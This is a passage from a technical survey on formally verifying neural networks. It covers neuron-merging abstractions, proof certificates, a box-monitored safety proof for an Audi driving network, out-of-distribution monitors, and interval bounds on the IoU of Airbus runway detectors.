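Both failures can be fixed. An activation function with negative outputs can be shifted upwards by a constant, which requires at most one extra neuron per layer to subtract the constant again. The hyperbolic tangent, whose values lie between −1 and 1, needs a shift of 1. A leaky ReLU has no lowest value, so shifting it works only on a bounded set of inputs. The shift probably makes the merged network looser, because the uncertain weights then multiply larger numbers. A function that jumps can be allowed to return any value in the gap at the point where it jumps.

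Sotoudeh and Thakur allow any abstract domain for the whole weight matrix, not only intervals. Octagons, for example, also bound the sums and differences of pairs of weights. In principle, the domain has to cover infinitely many weighted averages of the original weights. If it is convex, meaning that it contains everything between any two of its members, it only has to cover the finitely many matrices obtained by picking one neuron from each group.

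A richer domain can preserve relations that intervals lose. Suppose the network above has a third output that adds the two hidden neurons. The outgoing weights to the three outputs are then (0, 2, 2) for one hidden neuron and (2, 0, 2) for the other. Intervals also allow (2, 2, 2), which would make the sum of the first two outputs twice the third. An octagon can include the constraint that the first two weights add up to 2, so the third output remains the sum of the others.

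This theory covers fully connected networks. Convolution is a special case, but max-pooling is not, because its output depends on several neurons at once. Sotoudeh and Thakur left both to future work.

### One-sided merging

Many safety requirements only set an upper bound on an output, for example y ≤ c. Proving such a requirement for a smaller network also proves it for the original, as long as the smaller network's output is never below the original's. Elboher, Gottschlich and Katz built such networks in 2020.

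One method first splits neurons into copies. Each copy has outgoing weights of a single sign, and increasing its value either only raises the final output or only lowers it. The method then merges copies of the same kind. For each incoming weight and bias, the merged neuron takes the maximum across the copies if it raises the output, and the minimum if it lowers the output. Its outgoing weights are the sums of the copies' outgoing weights. Merging therefore never lowers the final output.

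In the two-pixel network, both hidden neurons raise the output. The largest weight from each pixel is 1 and the outgoing weights add up to 2, so merging the neurons gives 2(x0 + x1). This equals the upper limit of the interval network, so the one-sided method is no tighter here. However, it produces a network with ordinary weights, which any verifier can analyse. The method provides no lower bound, so a requirement such as y ≥ d needs a second network that bounds the output from below. Splitting can also produce up to four copies of a neuron, so the network may grow before merging makes it smaller.

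### GINNACER: exact at one point, valid everywhere

Interval networks and one-sided merging are global abstractions, which hold for every possible input. The linear bounds of CROWN and DeepPoly are local, so they hold only for the input region of one query, and an analyst has to recompute them for inputs outside it. However, they are usually much tighter than global abstractions.

Manino, Bessa and Cordeiro (2022) tried to combine the two in *Towards Global Neural Network Abstractions with Locally-Exact Reconstruction*. Their method, GINNACER, gives lower and upper bounds on the network's output for every input, and the bounds are equal at one chosen input, the centre.

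GINNACER relies on the identity ReLU(z) = z + ReLU(−z). Wherever a ReLU is active at the centre, GINNACER replaces it with the right-hand side, in which the remaining ReLU is inactive at the centre. Every ReLU in the layer then returns 0 at the centre. For the lower bound, GINNACER drops these ReLUs, which is sound because they are never negative. For the upper bound, a group of neurons shares one ReLU, whose weights and bias are the largest in the group, much as in the two earlier methods. GINNACER allows a group only if its shared ReLU is still inactive at the centre. The bounds therefore coincide at the centre in every layer and separate as the input moves away.

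The two-pixel network shows how this works. Take the centre x0 = 1, x1 = 0, where the first ReLU is active and the second is not. The first becomes (x0 − x1) + ReLU(x1 − x0), so both hidden neurons now contain the same ReLU and can share it without loss. The bounds are

x0 − x1 ≤ y ≤ (x0 − x1) + 2 ReLU(x1 − x0) = |x0 − x1|.

Wherever x0 ≥ x1, both bounds are exact. On the other half of the input box, the upper bound is still exact, but the lower bound falls to −1, so the range over the whole box is [−1, 1]. The looseness is 2, compared with 4 for the interval network, and the model has one ReLU instead of two.

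Manino and colleagues ran GINNACER on the 45 collision-avoidance networks, a fully connected MNIST classifier, a network that detects machine faults from sound, and the last 16 layers of a convolutional network that detects people in photographs, with those layers rewritten as fully connected ones. They report bounds several orders of magnitude tighter than those of the other global methods, and competitive with those of local methods. They compared only the bounds, not how many properties a verifier could prove with them.

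GINNACER removes ReLUs but saves little arithmetic, since the rewritten layer still computes the weighted sums of the units that were active at the centre. Running the abstraction takes about as much computation as running the original network, plus some overhead. Grouping a layer's neurons takes time proportional to its number of inputs times the square of its number of neurons, which becomes slow for wide convolutional layers.

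### Merging by value during a proof

Global methods compare neurons by their weights because they are not built for any particular input. Two neurons with different weights may have nearly the same value on every image in one query. Ladner and Althoff (2023), in *Fully Automatic Neural Network Reduction for Formal Verification*, merge neurons by value. They give up global validity, which they point out can lead to very wide output intervals. INNAbstract, a later method with interval weights, shrank the collision-avoidance networks to ten neurons, but some of its output intervals had a radius of up to 10^17.

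The reduction method needs an interval for each neuron in a layer, valid for all inputs in the query. It collects the neurons whose intervals lie within a tolerance δ of a common value y into a "merge bucket" and removes them from the network. Multiplying the removed neurons' outgoing weights by their intervals bounds their contribution to the next layer. The method adds the resulting interval to that layer's biases and keeps the weights as ordinary numbers.

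An example from the later work on proofs has five hidden neurons and one output. Three of the neurons have the intervals [0, 0], [0, 0] and [0.09, 0.11] and outgoing weights 1, 1 and −5. Removing them changes the output's bias from 0 to [−0.55, −0.45]. The remaining two neurons have the intervals [0.18, 0.22] and [1.4, 2] and weights −5 and 1, so the output lies in [−0.25, 0.65].

Plain interval arithmetic on the original network gives the same result, because it also multiplies each weight by its interval and adds. This reduction therefore loses no precision for an analysis with boxes, only for one that tracks dependencies, as Ladner and Althoff's does with zonotopes. For instance, merging both hidden neurons of the two-pixel network leaves a constant interval [0, 2], which is the box result, whereas zonotopes on the full network give the exact range [0, 1].

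CNN-Abs also replaces a neuron with an interval when it cuts that neuron. But the cut neuron becomes a free input that has the same value for all the neurons it feeds. In Ladner and Althoff's network, each neuron that the merged neurons fed has its own interval bias, so even this dependency is lost. In return, the merged neurons are removed completely.

The final formula uses each neuron's own interval, not the common value y. The bucket only determines which neurons to remove. In effect, the method removes a neuron if its interval is narrow enough and at least one other neuron falls into the same bucket.

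### Reducing and verifying at the same time

Ladner and Althoff decide which neurons to discard before computing a layer's zonotope, because computing one for every neuron first would save no computation. Before each activation layer, they put a box around the current zonotope, push the box through the next weighted sum and activation function with interval arithmetic, and choose the buckets from the resulting intervals. They then send the zonotope through the reduced layers, so they never need a zonotope for the full layer. The intervals are as tight as the box allows but ignore the zonotope's dependencies. This error does not accumulate across the interval computations, because each one starts from the current zonotope.

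Users specify the share ρ of neurons to keep, and a binary search finds a tolerance δ that gives roughly this share. The automatic version starts with a very small ρ and tries to prove the property. If the proof fails, it raises ρ and tries again, and at ρ = 1 it uses the original network. The reduction can therefore slow down hard queries, where several attempts fail, but it never prevents a proof that the underlying verifier would have found.

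A reduced network remains valid for any subset of the inputs it was built for, so a verifier that splits the input box can reduce the network once and use the result on all the pieces. For one property of the collision-avoidance networks, this kept 61% of the neurons and cut the average time from 7.38 to 4.21 seconds.

Ladner and Althoff tested network reduction in a closed loop, where a network controls a quadrotor drone. They took the set of states the drone could be in after four seconds, enlarged it by a factor of 1.5, and reduced the network for that set. The reduced network was usable in 60% of the remaining control steps. In each of the others, the states had left the enlarged set, so the analysis returned to the full network for that step.

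### Neighbouring pixels in convolutional networks

In the fully connected networks, Ladner and Althoff used fixed buckets at the values where the activation function flattens out, which are 0 for ReLU and both 0 and 1 for the S-shaped sigmoid. With δ = 0, the ReLU bucket removes only neurons that are inactive for every input in the query, so the reduction is exact.

Convolutional networks need a different choice of buckets. Neighbouring pixels often have similar colours, as in a patch of sky. A convolution applies the same kernel everywhere, so similar patches give similar outputs, but these can lie anywhere in the range of the activation function. Ladner and Althoff therefore also create buckets around the centres of the neurons' intervals. On a convolutional MNIST network with sigmoid activations, the fixed buckets removed hardly any neurons, while the new ones removed most of the second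 layer and the images still passed verification.

Merging neurons can also compress the input image. Two convolutional layers with a 1 × 1 kernel and a ReLU between them can copy an image unchanged, since pixel values are never negative. If these layers are placed in front of the network, merging their hidden neurons groups the pixels before the main analysis. For a CIFAR-10 photograph of a truck, with a pixel change of up to 0.01, 21 buckets covered all 3,072 input values. On the MNIST network with sigmoid activations, merging left an average of 28 of the 784 inputs and cut the average time from 4.59 to 0.78 seconds.

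### Neurons kept, time saved and precision lost

Each experiment on image classifiers used 100 correctly classified images. With a radius of 0.01 and δ = 0.01, the reduction kept 5% to 15% of the neurons in three fully connected MNIST networks, which had two to six layers of 256 neurons, and still proved the property for every image. At the same radius, the automatic version kept about 10% of the neurons on average in three convolutional CIFAR-10 networks, each with two convolutional and three fully connected layers. It also ran on a network about ten times larger than the others, with four convolutional layers of up to 32,768 neurons each.

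The verification time falls roughly in proportion to the number of neurons, because building the reduced network takes little time. Verifying the convolutional MNIST network without reduction took 3.76 seconds per image.

Ladner and Althoff report the number of images verified on the reduced network as a share of those verified on the original. They do not compare the width of the output intervals before and after the reduction, so they do not directly measure how loose the reduction is. The table gives both shares for two fully connected MNIST networks with six layers of 200 neurons.

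| Radius | Tolerance δ | Sigmoid network: neurons kept / proofs kept | ReLU network: neurons kept / proofs kept |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0.005 | 0.1 | 24% / 69% | 55% / 76% |
| 0.005 | 0.01 | 37% / 99% | 55% / 100% |
| 0.005 | 0.001 | 51% / 100% | 56% / 100% |
| 0.001 | 0.1 | 13% / 98% | 31% / 92% |
| 0.001 | 0.01 | 28% / 100% | 28% / 100% |
| 0.001 | 0.001 | 45% / 100% | 29% / 100% |

On the sigmoid network, a larger tolerance removes more neurons and eventually makes some proofs fail. On the ReLU network, the tolerance has almost no effect on the size, because most of the removed neurons are inactive throughout the query and removing them introduces no error. At the smaller radius, the largest tolerance keeps slightly more neurons than the next largest, because merging more neurons in early layers widens the intervals in later layers, so fewer neurons there can be removed.

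The radius matters more for ReLU networks. At δ = 0.01, the share of neurons kept rises from 28% to 55% as the radius grows from 0.001 to 0.005. All these radii are far below the usual MNIST radius of 0.3. At 0.3, most intervals would be wide, and the reduction would probably remove far fewer neurons.

For one difficult image of a 6, Ladner and Althoff also tracked the output bounds as ρ increased. The bounds tightened quickly, and the proof succeeded once the network kept 30% of its neurons.

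### Checking the reduction itself

Trusting a proof on a reduced network requires trusting the program that reduced it. *Abstraction-Based Proof Production in Formal Verification of Neural Networks* addresses this with the two-part certificate from the previous section, which combines a proof on the reduced network with a proof that the reduction is sound.

Marabou can already produce the first part for ordinary networks, as a tree of case splits that a separate program can check. The interval biases in Ladner and Althoff's networks require a small change to the query. Each bias can be encoded as a pair of inequalities, or as an extra input that is restricted to the interval and connected to the neuron with weight 1.

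For the second part, the checker receives the original network, the query and the reduced network. It starts from the original, with every bias written as an interval of width 0, and replaces one layer at a time. At each step it confirms that the remaining weights and biases match the originals, and that the new interval bias equals the merged neurons' outgoing weights times their intervals. If both hold, the new network's outputs include those of the network before it. Together, the steps show that the reduced network's outputs include the original's for every input in the box.

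Because the checker does not have to choose buckets or search, it can use exact arithmetic. This would remove the rounding errors of the program that built the reduced network, but only from the certificate, since the deployed network still rounds.

To save time, the procedure first verifies the reduced network without recording a proof. If verification succeeds, it then produces the two parts; otherwise, it refines the network and tries again. The certificates should be smaller than those for the full network, since a smaller network usually needs fewer case splits, but the 2025 paper presents a design and leaves implementation and measurements to later work.

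The paper's own example contains a mistake that such a checker would catch by multiplying the weights by the intervals again. The paper correctly computes the contribution of the three merged neurons as [−0.55, −0.45], but its Marabou query for the reduced network gives the output neuron the bias interval [−0.05, 0.45]. The two remaining neurons contribute 0.7 when all inputs are 1, so the query would place the output between 0.65 and 1.15, although the original network returns 0.2.

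## An Audi driving network: proving safety from the last layers

Robustness queries concern small changes to one image. A car maker needs broader statements, for example that a driving network never steers far to the left on any road that bends to the right. In *Towards Safety Verification of Direct Perception Neural Networks*, Cheng, Huang and colleagues (2019) tried to prove such statements about a network from Audi. The network, a hot standby, takes a camera image and returns the car's next waypoint and the orientation to take. It is a "direct perception" network, so it skips the conventional steps of finding the objects and lane markings in the image and then working out where the car can go.

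Networks of this kind can have millions of neurons, far too many for exact verifiers. Nobody can write the road condition, "the road bends to the right", as constraints on pixel values, whereas a robustness query only needs a box around one image. Cheng and colleagues report that if every possible image is allowed instead, the verifier always finds counterexamples, which experts reject because the images, some without any texture, look nothing like what a car's camera records. The requirement would also be false without the road condition, since some roads require steering far to the left.

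### A classifier for the road condition

Cheng and colleagues use a second network to define the condition. People label the training images according to whether the road bends to the right, and a small classifier h learns to predict these labels from the activations of a layer near the end of the driving network, whose weights stay fixed. The method requires h to classify every training image correctly.

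This layer is also the cut layer. For an image x, let f(x) be the vector of its activations, and let g be the rest of the driving network, so that the output is g(f(x)). The verifier then has to answer the following question:

Is there a vector n with h(n) = 1 for which g(n) steers far to the left?

The analysis covers only h and g, which are small and share the input n. It leaves out all the layers before the cut, which contain most of the neurons. The forbidden outputs must form a region that linear inequalities can describe, such as all waypoints more than a certain distance to the left.

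### Why the cut is sound

Suppose S contains f(x) for every image x. If no n in S has both h(n) = 1 and a forbidden output g(n), then the driving network never gives a forbidden output on a right bend. Cheng and colleagues state this as a lemma, and the reasoning is much the same as for CNN-Abs. If an image x of a right bend led to a forbidden output, f(x) would be a vector in S with both properties, which the verifier has ruled out.

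The argument holds only if h recognises right bends on every possible image, including those outside the training data. Abstract interpretation can compute a suitable set S layer by layer. CNN-Abs also derives its intervals from the network's input, but only for a small box of changes to one image. Here the computation must start from all images, so the intervals may be too wide by the cut layer to prove anything.

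### Bounds from recorded data

Cheng and colleagues therefore replace S with a box built from data. They run the training images through the network and record the smallest and largest value of each neuron in the cut layer. In their example, a neuron with recorded values such as 0, 0.1, −0.1 and 0.6 gets the interval [−0.1, 0.6]. This box leaves out noise and other images that no road camera would record.

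A new road scene may push a neuron outside its recorded range, so the proof holds for an image only if the image's activations lie in the box. While the car drives, a runtime monitor checks each camera image by comparing every neuron in the cut layer with its two recorded bounds, and warns if any value lies outside them. This is assume-guarantee reasoning in which the monitor checks the assumption on the road, because nobody can prove it in advance.

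The training data affect how often the monitor warns, but if it gives no warning, the proof covers the current image even if nothing in the training data resembles it. After a warning, the proof does not cover the output, and the car needs another source for its path. This could be a serious problem for a standby system, which may be in charge because the main system has already failed.

A simpler safeguard would be to run h in the car and block every far-left waypoint while h returns 1. For any single image, this protects the car as well as the proof does. But with the proof, the developer knows before the car is on the road that this block would never be triggered as long as the monitor raises no alarm.

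### What Cheng and colleagues proved

The data came from one segment of the German A9 motorway and covered different lanes and weather. After the cut, the network contained only ReLU layers and batch normalisation, which rescales each neuron by fixed constants after training. Exact methods can handle both, and Cheng and colleagues used one of these, mixed-integer linear programming.

The researchers proved that, whenever the condition checked by the monitor holds, the network never suggests steering to the far left when the road bends to the right. They could not prove that it never suggests steering straight on such a road, and they suspect the network itself is the main reason.

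The box may also be the cause. A counterexample at the cut layer is a vector of activations, not an image, so it can't be run through the full network to check whether the violation is real. The second requirement is also harder to satisfy. Far-left steering is far from the correct output on a right bend, so even loose bounds can exclude it. But h has to switch from 0 to 1 somewhere between a straight road and a clear bend, and the correct steering at that point is almost straight. A requirement that applies only to clearer bends might be provable.

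Some road conditions could not be included in a requirement. For traffic in adjacent lanes, the classifier did little better than chance. Cheng and colleagues explain this with the information bottleneck theory, according to which a network that reduces a large input to a few numbers discards whatever those numbers do not depend on. If the waypoint does not depend on the cars in the next lane, the late layers need not represent them.

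Cutting the network at an earlier layer might recover the information, but it would leave more of the network to analyse. The failed classifier is also a warning, because a network that ignores adjacent traffic probably violates any requirement that depends on that traffic. Cheng and colleagues suggest looking for a violation by collecting more data or deliberately altering images.

### Neurons that move together

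Let a and b be two neurons in the cut layer. In the recorded data, each ranges over [0, 1], and b − a always lies in [0, 0.1]. The box around the data is the whole unit square, where b − a can be anything from −1 to 1, but the recorded pairs all lie in a strip along the diagonal that covers 9.5% of the square.

Suppose the next layer computes the steering value b − a, where negative values mean left and values below −0.5 mean far left. Every recorded image gives a value between 0 and 0.1. But the box includes the corner a = 1, b = 0, where the value is −1, so the proof fails. The looseness is 2/0.1 = 20.

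Cheng and colleagues found that, for this reason, each neuron's minimum and maximum were often not enough. In some cases they also recorded the smallest and largest difference between each neuron and the next one in the layer. In the example, this adds the constraint 0 ≤ b − a ≤ 0.1, which brings the steering value back into [0, 0.1]. The new constraints are linear, so the same solver can use them. The monitor has to check them too, but Cheng and colleagues point out that one array instruction computes all the differences in a layer.

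A layer of d neurons has d(d − 1)/2 pairs, of which only d − 1 are neighbours. Bounds on neighbouring pairs also imply bounds on more distant pairs, but these are wider. If b − a and c − b both lie in [0, 0.1], then c − a is only guaranteed to lie in [0, 0.2]. The order of neurons in a fully connected layer has no meaning, so two neurons that move together may be far apart. Choosing the pairs by how strongly they correlate in the data would probably be better, and would add little computation to the monitor.

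### When the classifier is wrong

If the classifier h returns 1 on an image without a right bend, the verifier covers an image it could have skipped, which can make a proof fail but never makes it wrong. If h returns 0 on a right bend, the proof leaves out an image it should cover. Cheng and colleagues write γ for the probability that an image shows a right bend and h returns 0. They conclude that the guarantee holds with probability 1 − γ, provided that the network's output is safe on every training image of a right bend that h misses.

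This figure can make a bad classifier look good, because γ is a share of all images. Suppose 5% of images show a right bend and h always returns 0. Then the verifier finds no n with h(n) = 1, so the proof succeeds immediately. The guarantee holds "with probability 95%", although it covers no bends. Cheng and colleagues rule out this extreme case by requiring perfect results on the training images, but a classifier can meet that requirement and still miss many new bends. The share of right bends that h misses is a better measure.

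The monitor does not detect these errors, since an image that h misclassifies may have activations well inside the box. A developer has to estimate the miss rate from labelled images not used in training. If h recognises every one of 3,000 independent images of right bends, the true miss rate is below about 0.1% with 95% confidence.

### False alarms

A monitor built from minimum and maximum values never warns about its own training images, but it can warn about ordinary new images. Suppose a new image and the N training images are drawn independently from the same distribution. A neuron's value on the new image is then equally likely to take any rank among the N + 1 values, so it exceeds the recorded maximum with probability at most 1/(N + 1). The same bound holds for falling below the minimum. With d neurons, the probability of a false alarm is at most 2d/(N + 1).

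For 100 neurons and 10,000 images, this limit is about 2%. Cheng, Luttenberger and Yan (2023) give ten images per second as a realistic rate for a driving system in *Runtime Monitoring DNN-based Perception (via the Lens of Formal Methods)*. At that rate, 2% would mean a false alarm every five seconds. Recording the differences between neighbouring neurons adds 99 quantities and almost doubles the limit.

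Images from one stretch of motorway are not independent, so false alarms could be much more frequent on a new road. In *Unifying Runtime Monitoring Approaches for Safety-Critical Machine Learning*, Dario, Chenevier and colleagues (2026) split the data for their runway detector by runway, because images of the same runway are too similar to serve as separate training and validation examples. Their 6,410 training images came from only 22 runways.

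One way to make the monitor warn less often is to add a margin. The 2023 tutorial subtracts a small constant δ from each minimum and adds it to each maximum. The verifier then has to cover a larger box, and the proof fails if δ is too large. Another way is to warn only when more than a certain number of neurons leave their ranges. This is reasonable for a monitor on its own, but it invalidates the proof, which covers only vectors inside the box. To keep the proof valid, the verifier would also have to prove the requirement for vectors in which that many neurons take any value.

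### Several boxes

In *Outside the Box*, Henzinger, Lukina and Schilling (2019) independently proposed box monitors to detect images of classes that a classifier never learned. The classifier's confidence does not reliably identify such images. When Cheng, Luttenberger and Yan showed 10,000 clothing images to a network trained on handwritten digits, it assigned about 4,000 of them to a digit with a probability of at least 0.95.

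For each class, Henzinger and colleagues collect the activations of the correctly classified training images, group similar ones with a clustering algorithm, and put a box around each group. At runtime, the monitor accepts the predicted class if one of that class's boxes contains the new image's activations.

Using several boxes also helps with proofs. In the two-neuron example, cutting the range of a into ten equal slices gives ten boxes along the diagonal. In the slice where a lies in [0.4, 0.5], b lies in [0.4, 0.6], so b − a lies in [−0.1, 0.2]. No other slice gives a wider range, so the far-left proof succeeds without recorded differences. The lemma also applies to the union of the boxes. The verifier must run once per box, and the monitor warns if the activations lie in none of them.

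Smaller boxes cause more false alarms. On MNIST with five known digits, Henzinger and colleagues had to enlarge the boxes by 9% to avoid all false alarms, a figure they obtained from the test images. On German traffic signs with fewer than 1,000 training images per class, they used fewer clusters and enlarged the boxes by 10%. They also tried octagons, but boxes on four layers detected more unfamiliar digits than octagons on one layer, raised fewer false alarms, and took 2 seconds instead of 121. Because the number of layers also differed, this does not show that boxes are better on the same layer.

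In *Customizable Reference Runtime Monitoring of Neural Networks using Resolution Boxes*, Wu, Falcone and Bensalem (2021) choose the number of clusters by measuring how much of a single box is empty. They divide the box into equal cells and count the share that the cluster boxes touch. In their example, a single box around five points has 25 cells, and the boxes around the two clusters touch seven cells, or 28%. They also build boxes from misclassified training images, and the monitor returns "uncertain" for an image that falls into both kinds of box. Many such results mean either that the boxes are too coarse or that the network does not separate its classes well.

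Wu and colleagues tested their monitors with 10,000 digits and 10,000 pictures of clothing. The monitors on the last layer rejected very few digits but accepted many clothing pictures, though fewer when the clusters were smaller. Accepting unfamiliar images matters less when a proof accompanies the monitor, because the proof covers every image the monitor accepts. The remaining risk is that h is unreliable on such images.

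### Graded monitors

*Bounding Box Anomaly Scoring for simple and efficient Out-of-Distribution detection* (Yahiaoui, Daniel and colleagues, 2026) replaces the yes-or-no answer with a score, which is either the number of values outside the nearest box or the total distance by which they fall outside it. A threshold on this score sets the balance between false alarms and misses. The method also monitors convolutional layers. It summarises each channel by its minimum, its maximum and the share of positions where it is active, because a separate interval for each position in the grid would react to every small shift of the image.

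The table gives the share of ordinary images wrongly flagged as unfamiliar when the threshold is set to catch 95% of unfamiliar ones. The box figures are for one version of the method, which adds up distances and weights the classes by their predicted probability. The other figure in each cell is the best result from eleven existing methods.

| Training images | Clearly different images: boxes / best other method | Similar images: boxes / best other method |
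|---|---|---|
| CIFAR-10 | 18% / 24% | 34% / 34% |
| CIFAR-100 | 43% / 51% | 57% / 54% |
| ImageNet, 200 classes | 22% / 27% | 57% / 54% |
| ImageNet, 1,000 classes | 23% / 17% | 68% / 60% |

Boxes do about as well as the best alternatives, but none of these rates would be acceptable in a car that had to hand over control at every alarm. A box used in a conditional proof does not need to catch 95% of unfamiliar images, so its threshold could be much more lenient.

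A verifier could in principle use the distance score, because linear inequalities can describe the set of vectors whose total distance from a box stays below a threshold. The count score is less suitable, since it leaves a few values unbounded. Yahiaoui and colleagues also divide most of the monitored values by the length of their vector. This makes the boundary of the accepted region curved, so a linear solver would need a version of the score without this step.

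The network can be right on an unfamiliar image and wrong on a familiar one. Dario and colleagues therefore judge a monitor by whether it rejects the images that the network gets wrong. Safety gain measures the dangerous images that the monitor rejects, residual hazard the dangerous ones it accepts, and availability cost the harmless ones it rejects. On the Audi network, the far-left proof leaves no residual hazard for its own requirement, except on bends that h fails to detect. Other errors remain possible inside the box, including steering straight on a right bend, which Cheng and colleagues could not exclude.

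## Runway detection at Airbus: interval bounds on the predicted box

For a runway detector, intervals describe the network's output, whereas in the Audi proof they replaced a network's early layers. A verifier bounds the few numbers that locate the runway, and a separate calculation checks whether every box within those bounds is accurate enough.

The detector would be part of a system that guides a landing aircraft by camera. The detector draws a box around the runway, and the system crops the image to that box. A second network finds the runway's corners in the crop, and the system uses their positions to work out where the aircraft is relative to the runway. An error in the box therefore affects both the corner positions and the estimate of the aircraft's position.

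An object detector usually proposes many boxes per image. Each has four coordinates (its left, top, right and bottom edges), a score for each class of object, and a confidence score. Non-maximum suppression then removes boxes that overlap a more confident one. The standard measure of a box's accuracy is intersection over union (IoU), the area that the predicted and true boxes share divided by the total area they cover. IoU ranges from 0 for boxes that don't overlap to 1 for identical boxes, and a common requirement is at least 0.5.

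### From coordinate bounds to IoU bounds

In 2024, researchers from Airbus and the French aerospace research centre ONERA published a method for proving that the IoU stays above a threshold for every image in a set, such as all slightly brighter versions of one photograph. An existing verifier computes an interval for each of the predicted box's four coordinates, and a second step turns these intervals into bounds on the IoU.

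The simplest second step applies interval arithmetic to each operation in the formula. Suppose the true box is a 10 × 10 square, and the predicted box shares three of its edges while its right edge lies between 8 and 10. The predicted area and the intersection both lie in [80, 100]. The union is the sum of the two boxes' areas minus the intersection, so interval arithmetic gives

union: [80, 100] + 100 − [80, 100] = [80, 120]

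IoU: [80/120, 100/80] ≈ [0.67, 1.25].

The upper bound is impossible, since the IoU never exceeds 1. The true range is [0.8, 1], but the lower bound is too low to prove a threshold of 0.7. The predicted box lies inside the true one, so its area equals the intersection and the union is always 100. Interval arithmetic treats the predicted area and the intersection as independent, so its bounds include the impossible case where the area is 100 and the intersection is 80.

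The Airbus method avoids the loss by treating the IoU as a single function of four coordinates. If the other three edges stay fixed, moving the right edge towards its true position never lowers the IoU. Moving it right past that position enlarges the union but not the intersection, so the IoU falls. The same holds for each edge, wherever the other three are.

The smallest IoU therefore occurs with every edge at one end of its interval, which leaves 16 boxes to check. The largest IoU occurs when each edge is as close to its true position as its interval allows. In the example, only the right edge varies, and its two ends give the exact bounds, 0.8 and 1. *Detection as Regression* (2020) had already found worst-case IoUs by checking the 16 boxes, using coordinate bounds from a statistical method.

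If all four edges of the 10 × 10 box can be off by up to 1 in either direction, the worst of the 16 boxes is the 8 × 8 square, with an IoU of 0.64. Interval arithmetic gives a lower bound of 64/180, or about 0.36, which is too low to verify the box at a threshold of 0.5. At this threshold, the exact step can verify the box with errors of up to 14.6% of its side at each edge, while interval arithmetic can verify it only up to 6.5%.

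### Digits and runways

The Airbus researchers tested small networks that return one box per image, on handwritten digits and on images from LARD, a public dataset of runways seen during landing approaches. The perturbations were independent noise in each pixel, a uniform brightness shift, and a rescaling of all pixel values by the same factor. The table gives the share of runway images for which the method proved an IoU of at least 0.5, using CROWN, the linear-bound verifier, to bound the box coordinates.

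| Change | Size | Interval arithmetic for the IoU | Exact IoU step |
|---|---|---|---|
| Noise | 0.0004 | 25.0% | 97.2% |
| | 0.0006 | 2.8% | 75.0% |
| | 0.0008 | 0% | 27.8% |
| Brightness | 0.004 | 77.8% | 94.4% |
| | 0.006 | 38.9% | 86.1% |
| | 0.008 | 11.1% | 66.7% |
| Contrast | 0.01 | 69.1% | 82.5% |
| | 0.02 | 32.0% | 58.8% |
| | 0.03 | 13.4% | 38.1% |

The exact step made a similar difference on digits, raising the share from 0% to 66.6% at a noise level of 0.0004 and from 17.9% to 92.3% at a brightness shift of 0.001. The exact step takes longer than interval arithmetic, but its time is negligible compared with the time needed to bound the coordinates.

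The noise and brightness percentages for runways are all multiples of 1/36, so they probably come from only 36 images. The changes to the images were small. If pixel values run from 0 to 1, as is usual, a brightness shift of 0.004 is about one step on the 256-step scale of an ordinary image file, and noise of 0.0004 is about a tenth of a step.

Intervals were adequate for the four outputs but not for the layers before them, because an exact second step cannot make up for loose coordinate bounds. On runway images at a noise level of 0.0004, the proved share fell from 97.2% to 8.3% when CROWN-IBP, which uses interval bounds for the hidden layers, replaced CROWN. With plain IBP, the method proved nothing in any of the tests.

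The researchers also tested the detector along a landing approach, with brightness shifts of up to 0.002. It was least stable far from the runway, and the lower bound on the IoU fell to 0.34 in one image. This fits the calculation above, because a small box leaves less room for error in pixels. At a threshold of 0.5, each side edge can be off by about 3 pixels for a box 20 pixels wide and about 29 for a box 200 pixels wide. The bound of 0.34 may also be loose.

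They then compared their results with earlier proofs for the second network in such a system, which finds the corners. All the runway boxes in their test were stable under noise of up to 0.0002, but the corner network's limit was 0.00000001. They took the smaller number as a rough limit for both stages together. This does not prove that the whole chain is stable, because a change in the image can also move the crop that the second network receives.

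### Objects on the taxiway

Airbus also has prototype networks for taxiing, when pilots have to watch for obstacles on the ground. *Robustness Assessment of a Runway Object Classifier for Safe Aircraft Taxiing* (Elboher, Elsaleh and colleagues, 2024) verified one of these with Marabou, the exact verifier that CNN-Abs uses. The network is a classifier, so it receives an image already centred on an object and labels it as aircraft, vehicle, person or nothing. It has about 8,000 ReLUs, takes 32 × 32 greyscale images, and labels 1,145 of 1,342 test images correctly (85.3%).

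A brightness shift adds the same number b to every pixel. Elboher and colleagues represent it with an extra input layer in which b is a single input, bounded by [−β, β]. Contrast works the same way, with one input for the scaling factor. The decoder study used the same method for its shared rotation.

The table gives the results for six settings. The noise and brightness rows cover the 1,097 images whose analysis finished within 80 hours, and the contrast rows cover all 1,145.

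| Change | Size | Proved robust | Counterexample found | Undecided |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Brightness | 0.1 | 1,073 | 24 | 0 |
| | 0.5 | 958 | 139 | 0 |
| Noise | 0.05 | 235 | 325 | 537 |
| | 0.1 | 14 | 829 | 254 |
| Contrast | 0.5 | 839 | 306 | 0 |
| | 0.9 | 241 | 901 | 3 |

Elboher and colleagues conclude that the classifier is much more sensitive to noise than to brightness or contrast. For brightness, the direction of this result was certain in advance. A brightness shift of up to 0.05 is a special case of noise that can change each pixel by up to 0.05, so a network can't be less robust to brightness than to noise of the same size. The experiment does show how large the gap is. With a brightness shift of half the range from black to white, 87% of the images were provably safe. With noise one tenth that size, 21% were provably safe, and many cases were unresolved.

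The undecided cases come from noise because it lets each of the 1,024 pixels vary separately, while brightness and contrast each have one free input. Each Marabou query had a time limit of 22,500 seconds (6.25 hours).

The queries are nested, so the researchers saved time by often deducing one answer from another. On a grid of noise and brightness levels, the boundary between proved and violated cases is therefore a staircase, and the algorithm only has to trace that boundary. It ran 13,231 queries and deduced the other 59% of the answers.

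Airbus will not use this exact network in its products. Elboher and colleagues plan to try abstraction to verify larger networks, and cite the one-sided merging of neurons described earlier.

### Towards real detectors

The small Airbus networks predict the four box coordinates directly. Common detectors instead start from a large set of fixed reference boxes, called anchors, and predict how far to move and stretch each one. Converting these offsets into a box involves nonlinear functions, and the detector must also select from many candidate boxes.

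Brückner, Mercado and colleagues (2026), in *IoUCert*, extended the approach to three such detectors: SSD, YOLOv2 and YOLOv3. Their method finds the smallest IoU that the detector's intervals for the box's centre, width and height allow, without computing a separate interval for each edge.

Suppose the true box spans 0 to 10 horizontally, the predicted centre lies in [4, 6] and the predicted width in [9, 11], with the top and bottom edges exact. Separate intervals put the left edge in [−1.5, 1.5] and the right edge in [8.5, 11.5]. These intervals allow a box from 1.5 to 8.5, which has an IoU of 0.7 but a width of only 7, below the minimum of 9. No box with a width of at least 9 and a centre in [4, 6] has an IoU below 8.5/10.5, or about 0.81. The 16-box check is exact when the four edges vary independently, but here the left and right edges both depend on the predicted centre and width.

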